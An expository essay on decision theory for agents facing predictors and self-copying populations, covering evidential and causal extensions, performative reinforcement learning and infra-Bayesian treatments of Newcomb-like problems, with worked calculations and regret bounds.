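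A learner can also find a without any hypothesis about copying. Before each toss, the robot can pick one of the four rules for what to do in s0 and s1, follow it, and record the reward for the whole cycle under that rule. In the average robot's memory, "always a" will have the highest average reward, so the robot can find a by choosing the rule with the best average. Bell and colleagues mention earlier work on learners that assign values to policies in this way, and report that such learners usually converge to the policy with the highest expected reward among those they consider.

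Deciding before the toss also solves the Bayesian learner's problem. If committing to a rule is a separate action, it comes before the observation it is correlated with. A causal environment can then assign probability 2/3 to the toss landing in s0 after a commitment to a, and 1/3 after a commitment to b. This is wrong about the physics, since the commitment doesn't influence the coin, but it predicts the memories correctly whichever commitment the agent makes.

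Both remedies require the robot to keep its commitment after seeing the toss, when b would earn 0.1 more. They also require much more computation as the problem grows. With two actions, two states give four rules, but twenty states give 2²⁰, more than a million. In Kosoy's example, the copying follows right after the toss. If it came fifty tosses later, the robot would have to assign credit to stretches of fifty tosses, and the number of possible rules would become unmanageable.

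### Evidence from one's next action or from one's whole policy

Evidential decision theory seems well suited to the problem, because it counts what an action indicates as well as what it causes. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, found that it can be extended in two ways to agents that act and observe repeatedly. Their agent has a model of the world that includes a hidden state and assigns probabilities to the agent's own actions. An action-evidential agent predicts its next observation from the history and the action it is about to take. A policy-evidential agent also takes into account everything it would do later:

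action-evidential: P(next observation | history, next action)

policy-evidential: P(next observation | history, next action, later policy)

Causal decision theory has only one extension because a causal agent does not treat its actions as evidence, and so learns nothing from its plans.

Everitt and colleagues show how the two evidential agents differ by imagining a parasite that makes people want to pet cats. The agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and may later meet a kitten. The policy-evidential agent takes the fact that it would not pet a kitten as a sign that it is healthy, so it skips the doctor. The action-evidential agent draws no such conclusion before it meets a kitten, so it sees the doctor.

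The policy-evidential agent ends up with the same 0.433 as the value-based learner in Kosoy's robot example, even though before the toss it can condition on the copying action that will follow. If its model matches the average robot's memory, it expects s0 with probability 2/3 when it plans to choose a. But Everitt and colleagues require plans to be time-consistent, which means that the planned action must still be the best one at every later point. Once the toss is visible, b is better by 0.1, so the plan to choose a fails this requirement. The agent foresees that it will choose b and therefore expects s0 with probability 1/3.

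An evidential robot does worse because it sees the toss before it chooses, and it would give up as much as 0.233 in reward per cycle to avoid seeing it until afterwards. In Everitt and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. Both evidential agents similarly refuse to look, because they know they would take both boxes once they had seen the contents.

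In another of their variants, the agent can spend $300,000 on a binding contract to pay a $2,000 penalty if it takes both boxes. A causal agent buys the contract if it can do so before the prediction, because the penalty makes one-boxing the better choice and the predictor will foresee this. Similarly, a penalty of 0.2 for choosing b would turn b's bonus into a loss of 0.1 for the robots. "Always a" would then be ratifiable, and robots following it would never incur the penalty.

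Everitt and colleagues judge a decision theory by how much the agent wins. By that standard, causal agents fail in Newcomb's problem, and evidential agents fail in the kitten problem because they don't pet the kitten, though they could have enjoyed it without getting sicker. Everitt and colleagues conclude that neither theory is the final answer.

### Environments that respond to a deployed policy

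Much of the recent work on this subject is called performative reinforcement learning, where deploying a policy changes the environment, as when a recommender system changes its users' habits. A policy is performatively stable if it is optimal in the environment it produces, which is essentially the condition that Bell and colleagues call ratifiable. A policy is performatively optimal if it gets the most reward once its effect on the environment is included. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is performatively stable, while one-boxing is performatively optimal.

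Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, point out that earlier performative reinforcement learning algorithms looked only for stable policies. These algorithms repeatedly find the best policy for the current environment and deploy it. The same was true when several agents learned at once, a case that Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues (2025) analysed in *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games*. Chen and Huang's own algorithm deploys slightly different policies, measures the reward each earns in the environment it creates, and adjusts the policy in the direction that increases the reward.

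Applied to robots that choose a with probability p without regard to their state, such a comparison would work well. The average robot's reward per cycle is

(1 + p)/3 + 0.1 × (1 − p) = 0.433 + 0.233p

so it would remember 0.550 from a period with p = 0.5 and 0.573 from one with p = 0.6. A learner that followed this slope would end at "always a", even though b looks better by 0.1 in every single choice. Chen and Huang prove that their algorithm reaches an optimal policy in a reasonable number of steps, but under several conditions. The environment must change smoothly with the policy, the agent must visit every state often enough, and the reward must include a bonus for randomising that is large enough to outweigh the environment's response. The proof therefore covers a modified goal, and nobody has extended it to populations that copy themselves.

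Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, studies agents that draw a policy from a mixture at the start of each episode, in an environment that responds to the policy drawn. He proves that a learner that gradually shifts probability towards better-performing actions produces a mixture that is stable in a weak, local sense, even if the environment responds abruptly. In problems with a single state, local stability is the same as full stability, so the result covers the Repellor Problem, where no single policy is stable. In problems with several states, a mixture can be locally stable even though a quite different policy would do much better in the same environments.

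Stability of this kind still doesn't lead to one-boxing. Mandal evaluates each alternative policy in the environments that the existing mixture creates, ignoring how the alternative would change them. With prizes of 10 and 5, an agent that one-boxes a fraction p of the time would, by that measure, gain 5p by always taking both boxes. The gain is zero only if the agent never one-boxes.

Separate work changes the Bayesian learner itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent whose hypotheses are universes that contain it, so it predicts its own actions along with its observations. Such an agent can take its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do, and it cooperates with an identical copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines a similar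 change to AIXI, an idealised Bayesian agent that, without the change, treats its actions as coming from outside the world it predicts.

Kosoy's robots would give these agents a pattern to learn that a causal hypothesis cannot represent. When the robots choose between a and b by a fair coin, the average robot remembers choosing a in 50 of the 75 cases in which it was in s0, although its program chose a only half the time. A causal hypothesis assigns probabilities to observations but not to actions, so representing this excess takes a hypothesis about both. The agent would still have to use the pattern before seeing the toss, because evidential reasoning afterwards leads to b again. Meulemans and colleagues' convergence results also require the true universe to be among the agent's hypotheses, which they describe as a hard condition to meet.

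The infra-Bayesian agent that Aryal and colleagues programmed compares whole policies from the start. With $10 in the opaque box and $1 in the transparent one, it took only the opaque box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55 percent. But they had given it the payoffs and the accuracy, and they state that it had nothing to learn in this test.

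## How an infra-Bayesian agent treats Newcomb's problem

The agent that Aryal and colleagues programmed is a small working example of infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning that Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020. An infra-Bayesian agent learns from experience, as a Bayesian one does, but each of its hypotheses is a set of probability distributions, and it prepares for the worst distribution in the set. Kosoy and Appel built the theory for agents whose world is too complicated to describe fully. Such agents can't fully describe predictors, so the theory also applies to Newcomb's problem.

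### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

The usual guarantees for a Bayesian learner hold only if the true environment is among the hypotheses it considers, an assumption called realizability. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy gives two reasons why an agent in the real world can't satisfy this assumption. The agent has to compute with all of its hypotheses, so each must be simpler than the agent, but the world contains the agent and perhaps others just as complex. A perfect model of oneself also leads to paradox, because an agent that learned a prediction of its own action could do the opposite.

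Two learners who face each other have the same problem. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) describe Alice and Bob, who play a game and each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class H. A strategy that does well against everything in H may itself lie outside H, so if Bob uses one, Alice's assumption about him may be false. Kosoy and Pathak add that the assumption can also fail when Bob can predict what Alice will do.

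The infra-Bayesian remedy is to let a hypothesis describe only part of the world. Suppose an agent watches an endless sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0, while the odd-numbered bits follow a pattern that no program can compute. A Bayesian hypothesis has to assign probabilities to all the bits, but an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be the set of all distributions under which the even-numbered bits are 0, with no restriction on the odd-numbered ones. Averaging the distributions in the set would remove this freedom, because the average is a single distribution that assigns definite probabilities to the odd-numbered bits too.

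The set must be closed and convex, meaning that it includes its boundary and every weighted average of its members. For a single event, it is an interval of probabilities, such as 0.3 to 0.45. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a robot that cleans and cooks among people. Fixed probabilities describe the robot's own movements and the behaviour of objects fairly well, but describing the people's behaviour requires a set, partly because it may depend on how the robot behaved earlier.

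To compare policies, the agent calculates the expected reward that each one guarantees, which is the lowest expected reward over all the distributions μ in the set:

guaranteed reward of π = min over μ of E[reward | π, μ]

The agent then follows the policy with the highest guarantee, which is what the policy achieves when an imagined adversary called Murphy picks the worst distribution. In an example from Aryal and colleagues, one lever pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and a second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Both probabilities may change at every step for reasons unknown to the agent. Murphy would set them to 0.3 and 0.4, so the agent always uses the second lever, which guarantees at least a 0.4 chance of a payout at each step. A Bayesian agent has to choose a prior first. A uniform prior leads it to the second lever, but a prior concentrated on 0.7 for the first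 lever and 0.4 for the second leads it to the first. The infra-Bayesian agent stays with the second lever even if the first has paid out more often so far, because Murphy could have made the first lever look attractive to lower its odds later.

That agent has only one hypothesis and therefore nothing to learn. An agent that learns has several sets and a prior over them, and it values a policy by averaging the guarantees:

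Σₕ prior(h) × (guaranteed reward of π under h)

If the world satisfies one of the hypotheses, a successful learner eventually earns at least as much as the best policy for that hypothesis is guaranteed to earn. It often earns more, since the world is rarely as bad as the worst case the hypothesis allows.

### Sticking to a plan after new information

Planning for the worst case causes a difficulty when the agent observes something. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Diffractor (Appel's online name) and Vanessa, illustrates this with a fair coin. The agent sees the coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It is in one of two environments, COPY or REVERSE HEADS, and has no idea how likely either is. In COPY, it earns 1 for naming the side it sees and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it earns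 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

Saying "tails" after tails helps in COPY and costs nothing in REVERSE HEADS, so the only open question is what to say after heads.

| What the agent says after heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Guaranteed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

The first number in each sum comes from tosses that land tails, and the second from tosses that land heads. Before the toss, the better plan is to say "tails" both times. But once the agent has seen heads, each answer yields 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. An agent that considers only its current branch would find both answers equally good and might abandon the plan.

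The infra-Bayesian rule for updating avoids this by keeping two extra numbers with each distribution. The first is the probability the distribution gave to what the agent has seen. The second is the expected reward from the branches that did not happen, here 0.5 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS. When the agent weights what it can still earn by the first number and adds the second, it gets the same table as before the toss, so it says "tails".

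An agent that updates like this keeps to its original policy without a contract or penalty to bind it. To keep choosing *a* after seeing the toss, Kosoy's robots would need the same ability. But the agent's beliefs are more complicated than a Bayesian's, because what it should believe after updating also depends on its rewards and on what it would have done in the other branches.

### Murphy guesses the policy

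Each environment in a hypothesis is still causal, but Murphy knows the agent's policy when he chooses the environment. Kosoy and Appel use his choice to connect the policy with the contents of the box.

For each policy the agent might follow, the hypothesis contains one environment with that policy written into it as a guess. The environment treats the agent as the predictor would if the guess were right. If the agent ever departs from the guess, it enters Nirvana, a state of maximal reward. For Newcomb's problem, this gives

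| | Murphy guesses one box | Murphy guesses both boxes | Guaranteed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Murphy minimizes the agent's reward, so he never guesses wrongly. The agent therefore compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and takes one box. The dominance argument for two-boxing no longer works because neither row is better in both columns.

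The agent will never find evidence against the hypothesis that proving the predictor wrong leads to Nirvana, even though that reward looks odd. As Kosoy points out on AXRP, a good predictor's forecasts don't fail, so the agent never sees whether Nirvana follows a failed forecast.

Diffractor and Vanessa consider two sizes of reward. An infinite reward can represent any problem in which the environment responds to the policy, but it makes the mathematics ugly and does not work for policies that randomise. They therefore treat a randomising agent as one that requests random bits from a device in the environment. The device may be biased, or somebody may be able to read its output, as in Death in Damascus when the man has no trustworthy coin. The other option, a reward of 1 at every step from then on, fits better with the theory of learning but covers fewer decision problems.

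### Contradictions in place of Nirvana

Kosoy later found that Nirvana follows from the theory itself if a hypothesis may contain an empty set of distributions, which represents an impossible event. The minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention, so an agent that plans for the worst case values an impossible event as highly as the original Nirvana. According to a later note on the introduction by Diffractor and Vanessa, the trick started as a "weird hack that happens to work" and now follows directly from the mathematics.

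Fuzzy infra-Bayesianism, the newer version, also allows partial contradictions. The probabilities in a distribution may add up to less than 1, and the missing part is the probability of a contradiction. The model is called a supra-POMDP, after the partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent sees only part of the state. Here the hidden part of the state is Murphy's guess. One episode of a Newcomb-like problem goes as follows:

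1. Murphy guesses any policy.
2. If the agent's action agrees with the guess, the next observation has the odds that the problem assigns to the guessed policy.
3. If the action disagrees, all the probability on that branch vanishes.
4. When the episode ends, Murphy may make a new guess.

This version uses losses between 0 and 1 instead of rewards, so the agent looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case loss. Probability that has vanished adds nothing to the loss, so a wrong guess reduces the loss Murphy can cause to the extent that the agent's behaviour shows the guess to be wrong.

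In Newcomb's problem, let $1,000,000 be a loss of 0 and $1,000 a loss of 1. If the agent takes one box, a correct prediction gives a loss of 0, and a wrong prediction makes all the probability vanish, which also gives a loss of 0. If the agent takes both boxes, a wrong prediction again gives a loss of 0, but a correct one gives a loss of 1. The agent minimizes its worst-case loss, which is 0 for one box and 1 for both, so it takes one box.

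XOR blackmail is a problem in which evidential reasoning leads to the wrong choice. A house has a 1 percent chance of termites, which would cost the owner $1,000,000. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict whether the owner would pay. He sends a letter demanding $1,000 if and only if either the house has termites or the owner will pay, but not both. An owner who reasons evidentially pays when the letter arrives, because paying is then proof that there are no termites. But a policy of paying leaves the chance of termites at 1 percent and makes the letter arrive 99 percent of the time.

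On a scale where $1,000,000 in damage is a loss of 1 and the payment is a loss of 0.001, an owner who pays has a loss of 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099 if Murphy guesses correctly. If he guesses that she will refuse, her loss is 0, because in 99 percent of cases there is no letter and no damage, and in the other 1 percent the letter arrives, she pays and the branch vanishes. An owner who refuses loses only from the termite damage, which is 0.01 under either guess, so she does better by refusing.

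In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a fair coin. After heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. After tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Causal and evidential theorists both refuse to pay, because the coin has already landed heads and paying would just cost them $100. Yet a policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 on average, while a policy of refusing is worth $0. On a loss scale where winning $10,000 is 0 and losing $100 is 1, breaking even is 0.990. The table lists this problem with the others.

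| Problem | Policy | Loss if Murphy guesses right | Loss if Murphy guesses wrong | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take one box | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Take both | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| XOR blackmail | Pay | 0.01099 | 0 | 0.01099 |
| | Refuse | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Counterfactual mugging | Pay | 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.5 |
| | Refuse | 0.990 | 0 | 0.990 |

The loss of 0.495 arises when Murphy wrongly guesses that the agent refuses. The branch with heads vanishes as soon as the agent pays. The branch with tails survives because the agent does nothing there that could expose the guess, and the agent gets no money there. Murphy keeps half the probability and nearly the full loss on that half. This gives slightly less loss than a correct guess. In every row, a correct guess is at least as bad for the agent as a wrong one, so the worst case is the loss that the policy would actually have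 against the predictor.

### When both boxes are transparent

If the agent can see into both boxes, the result depends on what the predictor is predicting. Suppose first that the second box is empty exactly when the predictor expects the agent to take both boxes on seeing it empty. The best policy is to take only the second box if it is empty and both boxes if it is full, which earns $1,001,000. Infra-Bayesian agents find this policy. Murphy can't show an empty box to an agent that follows it, because the agent would take that box alone, which would rule out that branch.

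In the more familiar version, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box exactly when they expect the agent to take only that box on seeing it full. An agent that would do so should get $1,000,000. But Murphy can guess that it would take both boxes and show it an empty one. The agent then never sees a full box, so it never contradicts the guess. If the loss is 0 for $1,000,000, 0.999 for $1,000 and 1 for nothing, the agent does best by taking both boxes when the second is empty, for a worst-case loss of 0.999. What it would do with a full box doesn't change this loss, so by the agent's own standard, always taking both boxes is as good as any other policy.

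The pseudocausality condition excludes such problems. It requires an optimal policy that differs from every worse policy in at least one situation that can occur under the worse policy. One optimal policy here is "both boxes if the second is empty, one box if it is full". The policy "always both boxes" is worse, earning $1,000, but it differs only when the second box is full, which never happens to an agent that always takes both boxes. The other optimal policy, "always one box", fails in the same way when compared with "one box if the second is empty, both if it is full". Since neither optimal policy meets the condition, the problem is not pseudocausal.

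On AXRP, Kosoy suggests reading the condition as a standard of fairness. Any agent will fail if the environment punishes it just for being that kind of agent, so decision theorists have looked for a way to exclude unfair tests. Under Kosoy's standard, the environment can respond to what the agent would do in situations that might arise, but it can't punish the agent for what it would do in situations with probability zero. She says she isn't sure whether this standard is good enough.

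Even a slightly unreliable predictor makes the problem pseudocausal. Suppose the second box is full with probability ε even when the predictor expects the agent to take both boxes on seeing it full. Compare two agents that take both boxes when the second is empty. When it is full, the first agent takes only that box and the second agent takes both. If Murphy guesses "both" for a full box, the first agent now sees a full box with probability ε and takes only that box, which makes that share of the probability vanish.

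In a single episode, this does not yet separate the two agents. With ε = 0.01, each has a worst-case loss of 0.99 × 0.999 = 0.989. The second agent's average loss stays there however long it plays, since nothing it does contradicts the guess. Against the first agent, each wrong guess leaves only 99 percent of the remaining probability:

| Episodes | Takes one box when full | Takes both when full |
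|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 2 | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.989 |
| No limit | 0.001 | 0.989 |

A loss of 0 corresponds to a payoff of $1,001,000, so the last entry for the first agent corresponds to $1,000,000 per episode. Over 10,000 episodes, Murphy's best strategy against this agent is to guess wrongly about 90 times. More wrong guesses would lose too much probability, and fewer would leave the agent unharmed too often.

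Kosoy describes how an agent could supply the noise itself by occasionally doing the opposite of what it intended. The agent then models the predictor as guessing its intention before the random flip, and the result after the flip determines whether the box is full. The box will sometimes be full even when the guess is "both boxes", and the agent's intention to take one box can contradict that guess. The noise slightly reduces the agent's reward. Learning agents usually need some random exploration anyway, but Kosoy still finds the solution "a little hacky". She and Appel also have a version that assigns infinitesimal probabilities to events that never happen, which makes the mathematics much harder.

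### What the theorem covers

A theorem about the fuzzy model generalises these examples. Suppose a pseudocausal problem with finitely many policies and observations repeats forever, and the discount factor γ approaches 1. Then the smallest loss the agent can guarantee in the model with Murphy's guesses approaches the smallest loss possible against the real predictor. Policies that become optimal in the model also become optimal in the real problem.

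The proof depends on how much probability Murphy has to give up. If a problem is pseudocausal, any guess that makes an optimal agent do worse than it should must create a contradiction with some probability. Let k be the largest share of probability that can remain after such a guess. Then k is less than 1, and at most kᵐ remains after m such guesses. A few of these guesses affect only a negligible part of a long life, and many leave too little probability for the loss to matter.

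In the noisy problem, k is 1 − ε. If ε is 1 in 10,000, Murphy can make thousands of wrong guesses before most of the probability is lost, so the agent needs a far longer lifetime before one-boxing is clearly better. The theorem covers only the limit and doesn't give a number of episodes after which the agent does well.

The theorem describes the best policy under a hypothesis the agent already has, and it also doesn't provide a learning algorithm. If the hypothesis is one of several, and the agent's regret vanishes whichever of them is true, the agent must end up choosing as the theorem requires. Whether such an agent exists, how quickly it learns and whether a computer could run it are separate questions.

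### Regret bounds from 2024 to 2026

Kosoy and her co-authors have answered some of these questions in a simpler setting called robust bandits. In each of T rounds, the learner picks an option and an adversary picks any distribution of outcomes that the true hypothesis allows for that option. If V* is the highest reward that any option guarantees under the true hypothesis, then

regret = T × V* − expected total reward

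The learner's regret is measured against the best guarantee, not the best option in hindsight. This matters because, in some environments, regret against the best option in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length, according to an earlier result that Appel and Kosoy cite.

Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) introduced the setting and an algorithm whose regret over T rounds grows in proportion to √T for a large class of problems with linear structure. Reducing the average regret per round to a tenth therefore takes a hundred times as many rounds. Appel and Kosoy improved the bound's dependence on the number of dimensions of the hypothesis class from quadratic to linear. They also covered agents that move between states. With S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps, the regret is of order H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors, but their algorithm is not computationally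 efficient.

Kosoy and Pathak found the first efficient learner, for a special case in which linear equations connect the chosen option to the average outcome. A simpler version of their learner keeps an estimate of which averages are possible and repeats the option with the best guarantee under that estimate for a block of rounds. If the block's average outcome falls outside the estimate, the learner enlarges the estimate to include it. It never needs to discover possibilities that the adversary doesn't use. This version has regret of order T^(2/3), and a refined version reduces this to about √T, which is the best possible apart from logarithmic factors. Several slightly more general problems are NP-hard, so they probably have no efficient algorithm.

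One way to fit Newcomb's problem into this framework is to treat a whole policy for one episode as a single option, which Appel and Kosoy allow. A hypothesis can then pair the policy of taking one box with a full box and the policy of taking both with an empty box, without Murphy having to guess. The robots' remedy of choosing a rule before each toss works similarly, and here too the number of options grows quickly with the length of an episode. Bounds of this kind do not directly cover the fuzzy model, because they require every set of distributions to be nonempty, which excludes contradictions.

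### An infra-Bayesian agent in code

A short calculation explains the result that Aryal and colleagues got in Newcomb's problem with $10 in the opaque box and $1 in the transparent one. If the agent takes one box with probability p and the predictor's accuracy is q, the predictor expects one box with probability p(2q − 1) + (1 − q). The average reward is therefore

10 × [p(2q − 1) + (1 − q)] + (1 − p) = 11 − 10q + (20q − 11)p

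The expected reward rises with p if the accuracy q is above 0.55 and falls with p if q is below it, which is why the agent switched at that accuracy. At 0.55, every policy earns 5.5. The agent's choices matched the calculation in simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes.

Because the agent had the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, the test shows that it can plan, but not that it can learn. It also didn't need Murphy's guesses or Nirvana, since Aryal and colleagues let its beliefs depend directly on the policy it was evaluating. Any program that had the same information and compared whole policies would have made the same choices.

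Another experiment by Aryal and colleagues does involve learning, and it shows how much reward an agent gives up by being cautious. One of two levers gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In risky worlds, the better lever also has a small chance of causing a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which lever is better but none to whether the world is risky. The experiment compares this agent with Bayesian agents that always take the action with the highest expected reward.

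| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

In the mostly safe setting, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret is about a hundred times the Bayesian's. An agent that uses the worse lever 99 times, losing 0.4 each time, has a regret of 39.6. The infra-Bayesian agent's caution gives it an advantage only over a Bayesian whose prior is badly wrong.

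### Is this an older theory in disguise?

In Newcomb's problem, an infra-Bayesian agent is, as one objection says, an evidential theorist who gives no credence to mistaken predictions. But the infra-Bayesian agent refuses to pay the blackmailer and pays the mugger, whereas an evidential theorist does the opposite in both cases. They differ in the mugging because the evidential theorist stops considering the tails branch after seeing heads.

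The agent is much closer to updateless decision theory, in which agents follow the policy that looked best before they observed anything. Kosoy also makes this comparison, and claims on AXRP that when a pseudocausal problem repeats and the agent's prior includes the relevant hypothesis, the agent converges to the updateless payoff. In her view, updateless decision theory lacked a complete mathematical definition, and infra-Bayesianism provides one that also explains how the agent learns.

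A Bayesian could also try to choose the best policy in advance. The infra-Bayesian objection is that a Bayesian needs a full description of the world (realizability), and an agent can't fully describe something that predicts it. I think this is a good reason to want the theory, but the worked problems don't test the objection. Each specifies the predictor completely, so a Bayesian who chose whole policies would do as well.

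These results also depend less on pessimism than they seem to. If a wrong guess led to an infinitely bad outcome instead of Nirvana, and the agent assumed the best case instead of the worst, it would again compare $1,000,000 with $1,000 and take one box. Both agents take one box because they exclude wrong guesses. The case for assuming the worst therefore has to rest on the guarantees it gives in worlds that the agent can only partly describe.

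### The hot stove

A critic of the theory illustrates a gap in those guarantees with a hot stove. An agent has learned that the stove always burns its hand. Then the rain stops and the agent finds a coin in its pocket. None of its hypotheses explains so much good luck, because Murphy would have prevented it wherever he could. The agent is now in a situation that is practically impossible under its hypotheses, and no guarantee rules out that it will touch the stove.

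Suppose action Y costs 1 and action X costs nothing, while observing a 1 costs 10 and observing a 0 costs nothing. The agent's actions have no effect on what it observes, and each of its hypotheses only limits the probability of a 1 after each action. Consider a policy that chooses Y as long as the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and switches to X for good once the pattern breaks. This policy is foolish, but its regret vanishes under every hypothesis. If Murphy has little control over the observations, the pattern soon breaks by chance. If he has a lot of control, he prefers to show a 1 every time, because that costs the agent 10 per step, while the alternating pattern costs it only 6, including the cost of Y. Yet if the observations happen to alternate forever, the agent chooses Y forever, at a needless cost of 1 per step.

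More detailed hypotheses help. Suppose the observations are 1 at every position not divisible by a square number larger than 1, and 0 elsewhere, and the agent has the hypothesis "every fourth and every ninth observation is 0". Under that hypothesis, Murphy could add only about 0.6 per step to the agent's loss by showing a 1 wherever he is allowed to, but he would gain 1 per step by tricking the agent into choosing Y. The agent's regret would then be large, so a successful learner must not choose Y in response to this sequence. But this protection requires hypotheses that account for nearly all of the agent's good luck, and the critic doubts that these would be much easier to find than the complete descriptions a Bayesian needs.

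Low regret permits such behaviour but does not require it. A natural learning algorithm follows the best policy under some hypothesis that still looks plausible, so it touches the stove only if that hypothesis makes touching it worthwhile. But with a rich enough prior, there is always such a hypothesis. Touching the stove might improve the agent's luck elsewhere, either causally or through a connection like the one between a choice and a predictor's forecast. The agent may therefore have to keep trying harmful actions from time to time. It could avoid this by assuming that its actions don't affect what it observes, but then it would also take both boxes.

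## An infra-Bayesian hypothesis for a population of robots

Kosoy's proposal for the copied robots uses the same imagined adversary as before, Murphy, and the same reward for proving him wrong. Murphy now also chooses how old the population is when a robot is drawn from it, and the agent then lives through what that robot remembers.

### From a population to a single history

The hypothesis works as follows:

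1. Murphy picks a time n and guesses the policy that the robots follow until then.
2. A simulation runs the whole population up to time n, using the guessed policy and the world's rules for copying.
3. The simulation picks one robot at random from those alive at time n.
4. The agent receives that robot's observations, one after another.
5. If the agent ever acts differently from the robot, it enters Nirvana and gets a reward of 1 at every later step. It also enters Nirvana if it is still running after time n.

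All the copying happens inside the simulation, so the agent itself faces an ordinary sequence of actions and observations.

In the two-state chain, no single distribution could match the average robot at both step 2 and step 3. Here the hypothesis is a set with a separate distribution for each time. The one for n = 2 gives the history s0 s1 s1 a probability of 1/2, and the one for n = 3 gives histories that begin this way a probability of 2/3. For any robot drawn from the real population, the set contains a distribution that describes what it remembers, the one for its time and policy.

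Murphy usually prefers a late n because Nirvana is expensive for him. In the example with the bonus, a cycle pays at most 1.1, so let Nirvana pay 1.1 per cycle. If the agent always chooses a, Murphy guesses this correctly and the discount factor γ is 0.99 per cycle, the agent's score is

(1 − γⁿ) × 0.667 + γⁿ × 1.1

This is 1.06 if Murphy stops after 10 cycles, 0.83 after 100 and 0.667 after 1,000.

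### The coin toss again

Suppose for now that all policies, including the ones Murphy may guess, depend only on the latest toss and the cycle number. If Murphy guesses correctly and n is large, each policy earns the agent as much per cycle as it earns the average robot in the real population, so the policy "always a" does best.

A wrong guess doesn't help Murphy for long. Suppose the agent always chooses a, but Murphy guesses that it chooses b in s0. The simulated robots then remember the two toss outcomes equally often, and the agent exposes the guess the first time it sees s0. Murphy has a 1 in 2 chance of avoiding exposure for one such cycle and a 1 in 1,024 chance of avoiding it for ten.

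Every robot has one or two successors, so whatever the agent's policy, each outcome of the toss makes up at least 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3 of what the robots remember. A wrong guess about one cycle therefore fails with probability at least 1/3. This makes the problem pseudocausal, and the agent chooses the policy "always a". It keeps to that policy after seeing the toss, because infra-Bayesian updating preserves the original plan.

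This can fail when robots are deleted, because Kosoy's rules allow a robot to have no successors. For example, an action might delete a robot in s0 and do nothing in s1, while the survivors multiply fast enough to keep the population going. Murphy can guess that the agent always takes this action. Then no robot in the simulated population remembers s0, so the agent sees only s1 and never gets to show that it would have acted differently. Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes has the same difficulty, and a little random exploration helps in both cases.

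### How secure are the claims?

| Kosoy's claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The average robot's history fits the hypothesis at every time | Follows from the construction |
| The average robot learns the hypothesis | Assumes that the hypothesis is learnable |
| In an old population, the average reward is at least close to what the hypothesis guarantees | Follows if the robots learn |
| This guarantee equals the best average that any policy can achieve | Kosoy thinks so, but says it would be interesting to verify |
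| The same holds for any fixed way of weighting the robots | Kosoy says it should, without a proof |

A population is old if it has existed for much longer than 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is roughly how far ahead the agent cares about rewards. That number of steps must also be large, so that the robots have time to learn.

Learnability is a substantial assumption. The theorem about Murphy's guesses covers a problem that has finitely many policies and repeats in separate episodes, with a new guess in each. In the population hypothesis, a single guess covers the robot's whole life, and the number of possible policies grows with n. The regret bounds for robust bandits don't cover this case either.

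### Copying only the lucky

Kosoy's example compares two simple policies and doesn't consider robots that act on their memories of earlier tosses. The rest of this part and the next part apply her rules to such robots, using original reasoning rather than published results.

To keep the arithmetic simple, we replace the discount with a cutoff, so rewards count equally for the first 100 cycles and not at all afterwards. A large population of robots avoids copying during those cycles by choosing b in s0 and a in s1, which earns 0.55 per cycle on average. By chance, about 1 robot in 1,000 lands in s0 at least 66 times and earns at least 0.726 per cycle.

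After the cutoff, the lucky robots choose a in s0 and b in s1 and so double in every cycle, while the others still never double. Twenty cycles multiply the lucky group by about a million, and 99.9 percent of all robots are then descended from it. The average robot remembers at least 0.725 per cycle, compared with 0.667 for always choosing a.

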